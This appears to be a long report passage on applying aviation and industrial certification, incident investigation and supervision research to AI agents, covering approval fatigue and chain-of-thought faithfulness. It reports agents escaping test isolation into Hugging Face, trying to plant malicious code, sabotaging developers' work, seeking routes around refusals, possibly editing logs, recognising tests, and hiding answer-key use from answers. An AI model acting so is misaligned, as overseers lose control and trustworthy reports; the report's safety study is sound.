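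Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can repair only the errors that it notices and can undo. Tool failures are easy to notice because they usually come with an error message. Rabanser and colleagues simulated timeouts, server errors and garbled replies on 20% of calls, and most models coped well. The test was fairly mild, though. It allowed up to three retries, each more likely to work than the last, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently.

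Errors that produce no error message are harder to catch. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on the GAIA benchmark they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

Averaging several attempts can also reduce erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. But they note that averaging is impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent usually can't reset the situation and try again. For example, it can rewrite a draft email many times but can't recall one it has sent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists recoverability among the things to measure in any system that acts on the outside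 world.

Suppose the agent in the last row of the table can't undo ten of its 50 steps, such as payments and sent messages. Its chance of success falls from 95% to 87%, and those ten steps cause about 70% of its failures. A person who has time to check only a few steps should check those.

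## Can AI agents be tested, certified and investigated as industrial machines are?

Engineers have to show that an industrial machine's design is safe enough before anyone uses it, and when a machine fails, investigators find out why so that others can fix the problem. Both jobs depend on the design staying the same long enough to study.

### How industry approves a machine

Companies that write airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that aviation regulators accept as a way to show the software is fit to fly. Engineers first grade the software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). They break its requirements into smaller ones and link each to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, so an auditor can pick a line of code and find out why it is there. At level A, the tests must also show that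 each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a door opens only when the speed is low and the lever is down, testers must show that changing the speed alone changes the outcome, and that changing the lever alone does too.

The parent standard for chemical plants and refineries is IEC 61508, which sets out safety integrity levels. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises too high once in ten years, and society will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most one in 2,000 times it is needed. That falls within level 3, which covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Level 4, the strictest, extends to one in 100,000.

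ISO 10218, the standard for factory robots, depends more on the layout of the workplace. The company that installs a robot lists the tasks people will do near it, including clearing jams, and estimates the risk of each. It should remove hazards by design where it can, then add fences and interlocks, and rely on warnings and training only for what remains. Someone who must work inside the fence while the robot is powered moves it at no more than 250 millimetres a second, holding a switch that stops the robot when released. This procedure addresses the maintenance work during which many of the people in the robot studies died.

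After a serious air accident, international rules require an investigation whose sole purpose is to prevent future accidents. If investigators find a flaw in the design, regulators can order every operator of that aircraft to correct it. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to an office at NASA, which removes the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. These reports include near accidents that injury statistics leave out.

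Certification can fail badly. The 737 MAX was certified when two of the aircraft crashed. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the US House of Representatives traced the crashes to commercial pressure, faulty assumptions about how pilots would perform, concealment at Boeing, and Boeing's excessive influence over its own oversight.

### Which steps a learned model breaks

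Bloomfield and Rushby divide the assurance of a critical system into eight steps. The table gives their steps for an autopilot and where they see difficulties for learned models. The difficulty in the last row is an inference from the others.

| Step | Example for an autopilot | Hard for |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the environment | Weather, sensor faults, trained pilots | General models |
| State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range | General models |
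| Find the hazards | The nose drops without a command | General models |
| Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | General models |
| Check that they cover the hazards | Ask what one bad sensor could do | General models |
| Specify how the system works | Design of the control software | Any learned model |
| Verify the design and code | Code review, analysis, tests | Any learned model |
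| Argue the whole case | Submission to the regulator | Any case with gaps above |

Verification is the step that aviation does best, and using a learned model removes it. Engineers can trace a rule such as "never rebook a passenger without consent" to training examples and to a line in the agent's instructions, but neither determines what the agent will do the way code does.

The company that trains a general model also can't know what everyone will use it for and so can't list the hazards, though the company that deploys it often can. An airline that uses an agent only to rebook cancelled flights can work out how the agent might strand a passenger and set requirements to prevent it. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. By that logic, a regulator would certify the rebooking service rather than the model inside it.

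### What testing can show by itself

If engineers can't verify a model by understanding it, they have to rely much more on testing. If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, testers would see no failures less than 5% of the time, so if they see none, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

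| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below | Running time at ten minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 in 100 | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 57 years |

A developer can run a thousand copies of an agent at once and finish the 57 years of testing in three weeks. Judging the results is harder, because checking 3 million of them at one minute each would take about 28 people a full year. An automatic checker is faster, but if it misses half the failures, the true limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

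The test is also hard to pass. An agent that fails on average once in a million tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 28 million.

The trials must also resemble real use. Running each of 1,000 tasks 3,000 times gives 3 million trials and is a good way to find erratic errors. But those trials sample only 1,000 situations, so an agent that passes every trial could still fail consistently in nearly 3 of every 1,000 situations that users bring to it.

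Two 1993 papers made the underlying argument about ordinary software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

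Reliability growth modelling is a shortcut in which testers fix each fault as they find it and use the trend to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. For one experimental program, the model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing a program and fixing its faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be fixed early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In a command and control system they studied, total test time after the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time between failures. After the 130th, it was 70 times. They also warned that a repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so testers can regain confidence only by running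 the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This warning applies even more strongly to retraining a learned model.

Regulators never solved this problem for aircraft. According to *Design for Validation*, a British official admitted that his agency had certified the Airbus A320 although it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes wording from the aviation software standard DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not deserve confidence. Aviation relied on disciplined engineering and close study of the code, and its later record suggests that this worked. Developers of AI agents face the same statistical limit but cannot study the code in the same way.

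This matters less when the reliability target is modest. A company that can accept one failed task in 1,000 needs 3,000 trials without a failure, which it can run in an afternoon if it has enough copies of the agent. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The difficulty begins when one failure could do great harm, or when an agent does so many tasks that even rare failures add up.

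### What regulators and developers propose

Aviation regulators have started with narrow learned systems whose training ends before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes these from systems that keep learning in use, and recommends starting with low-risk applications. The roadmap does not set certification rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its methods in more detail. Its guidance on machine learning describes "learning assurance", in which developers show that their training data cover the conditions the system will meet and measure how well the system performs on new data. In 2025 the agency formally proposed rules on trustworthy AI. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint standard since 2019. These efforts are much better suited to a system that recognises runways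 in camera images than to an agent that can use any website.

For general models, the leading proposal is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note its history in safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended it as one way for developers to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough. The method can be used where no agreed tests exist because developers may choose their own evidence, though they have to defend the choice.

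That freedom also makes it easy for developers to persuade themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby want each case to include "defeaters", written doubts that the developer must answer or accept as a remaining risk. For example, if a developer argues that an agent never pays strangers because it passed 10,000 tests, a reviewer might object that every test was in English. Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual tests of AI models, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, give very low confidence, so a well-written case could still rest on weak evidence.

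OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include live monitoring that can pause a training run, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, so good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

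By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before each new stage, including external deployment. OpenAI's advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the decisions. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to convince a public authority that can refuse it a certificate.

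### How long a certificate would last

Boeing has released four generations of the 737 since the 1960s. Airlines install software updates in between, but engineers must work out what each change affects and repeat the relevant checks. AI models change much faster. The three companies in Rabanser and colleagues' study each released one of the tested models every five months on average, and other models in between. Even if testers completed 3 million trials of one version without a failure, that version might be obsolete by the time a regulator had reviewed the results.

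An operator can reduce the problem by staying on one version, provided the supplier keeps it available, but it gives up improvements, including safety improvements. Fast replacement also lets a developer send a correction to every user within hours, whereas US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Developers can automatically rerun a large set of tests on each new version. But if they keep correcting the model until it passes those tests, the tests stop being a fair sample of what users will ask for.

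### Investigating an agent

In some ways agents are easier to investigate than aircraft. Logs can record every message and tool call, and investigators can rerun the agent hundreds of times from the moment before the mistake, which they can't do with a plane crash. They can use the reruns to estimate how often the mistake happens, even if none repeats the original exactly, then change one instruction and see whether the rate falls.

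However, the logs have to be trustworthy. An autopilot can't edit the flight recorder, but an agent with access to a computer might be able to change its own records. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, argues that investigators should not accept an agent's account of its own conduct in place of tool logs, network records and statements from the people affected.

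The greater weakness is in how the findings are handled. OpenAI set up a disclosure process in September 2026 and published six cases with it (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), one of which dated from October 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no common standard for such disclosures and said it would work on one with other developers and regulators.

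The US government followed in October with voluntary practices for control incidents, in which a highly capable agent seriously oversteps its task or oversight without being told to. According to Eurasia Review, the government recommends that developers preserve the evidence, notify the people affected and check containment before resuming work. California's law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act also require certain developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to both laws. But these laws concentrate on severe harm or catastrophic risk, so many near misses fall outside them.

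Eurasia Review's article calls for a short shared record of each near miss, covering the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, how people detected and contained it, and the conditions under which work resumed. Its example is an agent in a British government test that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose maintainer rejected the code. Developers who read the record could check their own tests for the same gap. The article accepts that small laboratories might struggle with the cost and that some details would help attackers. It proposes common templates and confidential technical reports alongside public summaries.

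A confidential system would also need developers to believe that reporting won't harm them. Pilots can believe this because the FAA limits penalties, but an AI company that reports a near miss may give its competitors a story to use against it. Even a good report can't have quite the same effect as in aviation, where a regulator can order one specific change to thousands of identical aircraft. After an agent incident, the most reliable fix is often a change to the software around the model.

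### Putting a fence around an agent

A factory does not need to prove that a robot's program is perfect if a fence keeps people away from it. Similarly, a company can restrict an agent to read-only database access, approved payees or a spending limit. These limits are ordinary software, small enough for engineers to verify by established methods, and they keep working when someone replaces the model.

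They also make the statistics easier. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task in 1,000, and the payment software fails to block one such attempt in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden payment goes through once in 10 million tasks. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million tasks with no forbidden payment going through. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 tasks in which the agent attempts no forbidden payment, and 30,000 forbidden payments that the software blocks. The refinery makes the same calculation when it multiplies the frequency of high pressure by the failure rate of the shutdown system.

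The weak point in testing AI agents as industrial machines are tested is the assumption that hazards arise independently of gaps in the safeguards. Unlike pressure in a vessel, a capable agent that meets a limit while pursuing its goal may try another route, and would then find a rare gap far more often than random testing suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them, and has its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps first.

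Limits also work only where a simple program can recognise the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking a result is easier than producing it. A simple program can detect a payment above $500, but it can't tell whether an email to a customer is accurate. The company could let the agent only draft emails, but then a person has to read every draft carefully enough to catch the bad ones.

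## Do the known failures of human supervision carry over to people who oversee AI agents?

A company that has a person read an agent's draft emails relies on that person to stay attentive, which the accident record suggests is hard even for professionals. Airlines select their pilots, train them for years and test them regularly in simulators, where an instructor can safely simulate an engine failure. FAA rules limit how long US airline pilots may work without rest. Flying is their only job in the cockpit, and designers have arranged the instruments so that pilots can quickly see the aircraft's state. Factory workers often had much less preparation, like the die-casting operator with his one-week course.

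The person overseeing an AI agent is usually a user with a task of their own. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug, for example, supervises the agent while trying to get the bug fixed. Users supervise mainly through permission prompts, which pause the agent until the user decides whether to allow an action, such as deleting a folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that display "Allow this action?" with no context.

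Most of the evidence concerns software developers, who took up agents first. They understand computers better than most people, so other users will probably find supervision harder.

### Sheridan's five stages

The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term supervisory control for work in which a person directs a machine that carries out the task. He divided it into five stages. The supervisor plans by settling the goal, limits and approach, then teaches by turning the plan into commands the machine can execute. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and, if necessary, intervenes by changing the commands or taking over. Afterwards the supervisor learns from what happened in order to plan better next time. An airline pilot, for example, chooses a route, enters it into the flight computer, watches the instruments, takes the controls if the aircraft strays and reviews the flight after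 landing.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how well these stages fit coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. They also analysed 102 discussion threads from developer forums on Reddit. The developers saw Sheridan's stages before drawing, so their drawings may resemble his scheme more than they otherwise would. Even so, the developers changed most of the stages.

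Planning is the part of supervision that carries over best to AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users also seem to read plans critically. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Part of that gap must be because plans need changing more often than routine commands do. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it concerns the user's own goal and uses ordinary language.

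A supervisor learns less about an agent from its plan than about an autopilot from its flight plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. To save effort, some assumed that the agent would do what its plan described.

Teaching largely merges with planning, because the agent can act on the written plan directly. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude can see the number on a display, but a developer who leaves something out of a plan gets no such cue, and the agent fills the gap with a guess. Permission limits do not solve this problem, because agents can do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions, as practitioners described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

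Monitoring changes most, because agents work faster than people can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five. Each prompt to Claude Code leads to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read. Yet Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of the agent's turns end within about 45 seconds. The Pinnacle Airlines crew had some time to notice their jet losing speed as it climbed, but a user who notices that an agent has deleted a folder usually does so afterwards.

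Many developers therefore stop watching. Park and colleagues had to add a "wait" stage, in which people start another agent, do other work or, in one participant's case, watch YouTube. They also added a "review" stage for checking the finished work. In their first 30 Reddit threads they marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. The difference suggests that developers now do much of their supervising after the agent has acted, although passage counts don't measure time spent. Supervising afterward is reasonable for code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late when a command has already changed a live database.

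A user can easily stop an agent by pressing a key, but first has to know that something is wrong. If the user refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to proceed. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* felt that this ignored a decision they had already made.

An earlier mistake is a useful warning sign. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed records of coding agents and found that they could predict errors better by taking into account when previous errors had occurred. This makes sense, because an agent that has misread a file goes on to act on the misreading. The analysis was exploratory and its main test set had only 52 errors, but it supports the simple rule that a busy user should look more closely after the first mistake. Yan and colleagues also calculated when a person should take over, but they assumed that supervision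 makes further errors less likely and did not measure whether it does.

In the last stage, Sheridan's supervisor gains experience. The developers Park and colleagues studied often wrote what they had learned into a file that the agent reads at the start of later tasks. This saves them from repeating the same correction, but it doesn't give them the practice Sheridan's supervisor gets. Experience with one model may also mislead them about its replacement a few months later.

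### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt solves the speed problem because the agent waits for an answer. But a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and people who answer that many develop approval fatigue and stop reading them closely.

Anthropic tested human oversight of AI agents with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

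Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a separate automatic classifier reviews each action instead of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that people review commands poorly. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so they may have approved commands more freely than they would at work. And if the people who answered prompts fastest were the most likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects which people got that far rather than fatigue.

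Other research suggests the same conclusion, however. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Bainbridge's operators had too little to watch, whereas an agent's user sees constant activity, nearly all of it harmless. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That would be sensible if 97% of the commands were safe, but the harm comes from the few that are not. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 100 prompts a day, 250 days a year. The developer would see 25 dangerous commands a year and, at the testers' rate, approve about 22 of them.

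Many people avoid the prompts altogether. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic sees the rise with experience as a gradual build-up of trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

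Standing permissions can also cause a form of mode confusion. Some tools let the user allow an action once, for the whole session or for longer. A user who forgets choosing the longest option will expect a prompt before the action, but the tool will act without one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt told the user too little. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The reports cannot show how many people approve everything and come to no harm.

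### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in two ways: delegating the work takes away the practice that maintains people's skills, and long runs of routine approvals wear down their attention. Fatigue passes with rest, but people need practice to regain a lost skill.

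Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that conventional autopilots don't have. Developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward plans and summaries that are easy to approve, making problems harder for the next overseer to notice.

Theirs is a position paper without new data, and it draws on different kinds of evidence for each part of the argument.

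| Part of the argument | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop checking carefully | Interviews with developers, developers' own accounts | Older automation studies, including one on drone operators |
| Skill and judgement fade with use | Little | Doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, people who wrote essays with a chatbot |
| Careless approval makes later models harder to oversee | No direct measurement | Studies of people who prefer flattering chatbots |

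The first part has the best support for agents, including the large experiment on planted commands. Some of the paper's support comes from an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi also co-wrote. The second part relies mostly on evidence from other technologies. The third is a plausible mechanism that still needs testing, perhaps by training one model on the approvals of rested people and another on those of tired people.

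Recent programming experiments help to fill the gap in the second part, though they mostly involve simpler AI assistance than an agent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 developers. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and had not saved a significant amount of time. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 26 students worked without AI and 29 with ChatGPT. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had handed in, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. At a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Poor recall of their own code would make it harder for people to find faults in it.

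*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar effect with logic puzzles. People who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse once it was gone, although weaker solvers may also have asked more often. Worse results were associated with less independent thinking, so an assistant that gives hints or makes people try first might do less harm.

These experiments show people learning less, not experts losing skills they already have. The evidence on experienced developers is mostly self-reported. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey in which 64% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, but 96% also reported at least some learning benefit from AI.

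The effect of losing a skill depends on which skill it is. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, people whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, against 4% for novices. Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs succeeded almost as often as people in them (29% against 34%). A developer who forgets the details of a programming language may therefore lose little of their ability to supervise, while one who no longer understands how the company's payment system works may lose a lot. But a success can be verified by passed tests or the user's confirmation, and neither would reveal a hidden security fault. Programming skill may matter more for finding those faults.

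### What agent users have in their favour

Experienced users also interrupt more. People with about ten Claude Code sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but only about a third of interruptions supply missing information or a correction. Others happen because the agent is slow or because the user already has what they need. People who got poor results may also have given up before becoming experienced users. The figures do not measure how often a user should have interrupted and didn't.

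Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. An operator who gets a question at the right moment does not need to watch continuously. But an agent can only ask about a problem it detects, and Rabanser and colleagues saw no recent progress in detecting problems on the GAIA tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

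The users' strongest advantage is that they can often undo the agent's work. Software developers keep earlier versions of their code. An agent that stops halfway through a task also usually does no harm, and Bainbridge worried least about lost skill in situations where stopping is safe. Anthropic estimates from nearly a million actions by agents on its public service that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

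Even at that low rate, an agent that takes 100 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones in a working week. The estimate comes from a model that read each action in isolation, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. Agents that mainly send messages or make payments will take a higher share of irreversible actions. Humans also appear to be involved less often in difficult work, with some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

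### Which lessons transfer

Vigilance failures carry over to people who oversee AI agents, and are more serious there. No airline asks its pilots to approve every movement of the tail, but people overseeing agents can face decisions at that level of detail with no training or rest rules. They are also more likely to lose track of what the system is doing, because an agent acts faster than anyone can follow, although the results are milder where the user can undo them.

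Skill loss probably carries over to people who oversee agents, but its size is unknown. None of these studies measured how well the same people supervised agents before and after months of use. Beginners can also direct an agent from the first day and never acquire the skill, whereas airline pilots learn to fly by hand before spending years with an autopilot.

The difficulty of taking over in an emergency transfers least, since most agents can wait while the user works out what has happened. The exceptions are payments, sent messages and commands on live systems, where the user has to make the right decision before the agent acts.

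Some of industry's remedies for supervision failures would reach only some of the people who oversee AI agents. A company that employs overseers can train them, rotate them and make them do some of the work unaided, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but these measures don't reach someone using an agent at home. Better displays could reach everyone, but they may help with only part of the job. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard showing which of their agents needed attention. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, but did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement in either.

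Automatic checks make the user's attention less critical, but a person may catch little that they miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers refused only six of those, so 110 would have gone through both checks. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Six is a small number, but it suggests that commands the classifier misses also tend to look harmless to people.

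Auto mode also leaves users with the kind of job Bainbridge warned about. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval, and someone who stopped watching hours ago has to judge the commands in a session that has already gone wrong. People might read a rare prompt more carefully than the hundredth of the day, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

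Companies could find out whether these failures carry over by planting harmless errors in an agent's work and recording whether overseers catch them. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses an error should get a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance.

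## What happens when the automation explains itself in fluent language?

People who oversee an agent can inspect its work or read its account of that work, and reading the account is usually quicker. Psychologists studied a simpler version of this choice in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had begun to alert pilots to problems they used to find by scanning their gauges.

### What a prompt does to the person reading it

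Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The instructions warned that the aid, unlike the gauges, could be wrong.

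Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (2.44 of six), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the false instructions (3.92 of six), although contradicting information was on the same screen. Skitka calls a missed event an omission error and a followed false instruction a commission error.

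On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But the more they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges, the more errors they made.

| Average number correct | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

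The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed, so by simple count it helped. But if a mistake on the 12 events where it failed had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. It also shifted the errors, so that most of the aided students' remaining mistakes were on those 12 events.

Pilots, who may be more careful than students in a laboratory, did something similar. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so.

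### The pilot's questions

Those alerts were a few words long and gave no reasons. When an autopilot did something unexpected, pilots asked what it was doing, why, and what it would do next.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, explained why these questions are hard to answer in a modern cockpit. A mode error can happen only when a machine responds differently to the same action in different modes and the person using it has lost track of the current mode. Advanced autopilots also change mode by themselves, for instance when they reach a set altitude, so pilots can't rely on remembering their last command. When Sarter and Woods took 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight that included an aborted take-off, only four responded correctly. Mode errors can be fatal. In 1990 an airliner crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after a pilot unknowingly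 selected a descent mode that idles the engines.

Pilots often can't work out the reasons afterwards either. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. Between 19% and 86% of answers were complete and correct, depending on the event.

An AI agent appears to remove the problem, because the user can ask it why it changed a file, get a clear answer in ordinary English within seconds, and ask as many follow-up questions as they like.

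### Indicators and explanations

That answer differs in kind from anything on an instrument panel. Wiring or ordinary software connects an indicator to the machine's state. For example, the light that shows an autopilot is engaged depends on the same value that decides whether the autopilot is steering. A model generates an explanation token by token, as it does all its output, and only its training and the text it has been working from connect the explanation to the state it describes.

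A coding agent's screen often shows both indicators and explanations. If the software has put the agent in read-only mode, the "read-only" label on the screen is an indicator. The model may also write "I only have read access" as an explanation, but it could write that whether or not it was true.

Indicators can also be wrong, as the false fire message was, but engineers can trace the error to a sensor or a piece of code, and the same repair works on every copy. Explanations can cover more than indicators, since no light on a panel shows *why* the machine did something.

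### Do models' reasons match the causes of their answers?

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer. They add a misleading hint to a question, see whether the model's answer follows the hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the user-visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

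Both mentioned the hint in 32% of these cases. In 55%, the reasoning mentioned it and the answer left it out. In 12%, neither did. The results varied enormously between models:

| Model (tested by March 2026) | Cases that followed the hint | Hint in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
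| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint. Models' answers usually mentioned that the model had followed a professor's hint, but in 63% of the cases where a model used a leaked or unauthorised answer key, only its reasoning mentioned this.

A reader would have learned about the hint a third of the time from the answers alone, and 88% of the time from the answers and reasoning together. The second figure is probably too high, because Young's search terms include "consistent", "pattern" and "source". These words turn up in ordinary reasoning, and the reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens, so chance matches are likely. On the other hand, a keyword search misses paraphrases. Young also counts every answer that matches the hint's wrong option as influenced,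 though the models may have chosen some of those without the hint.

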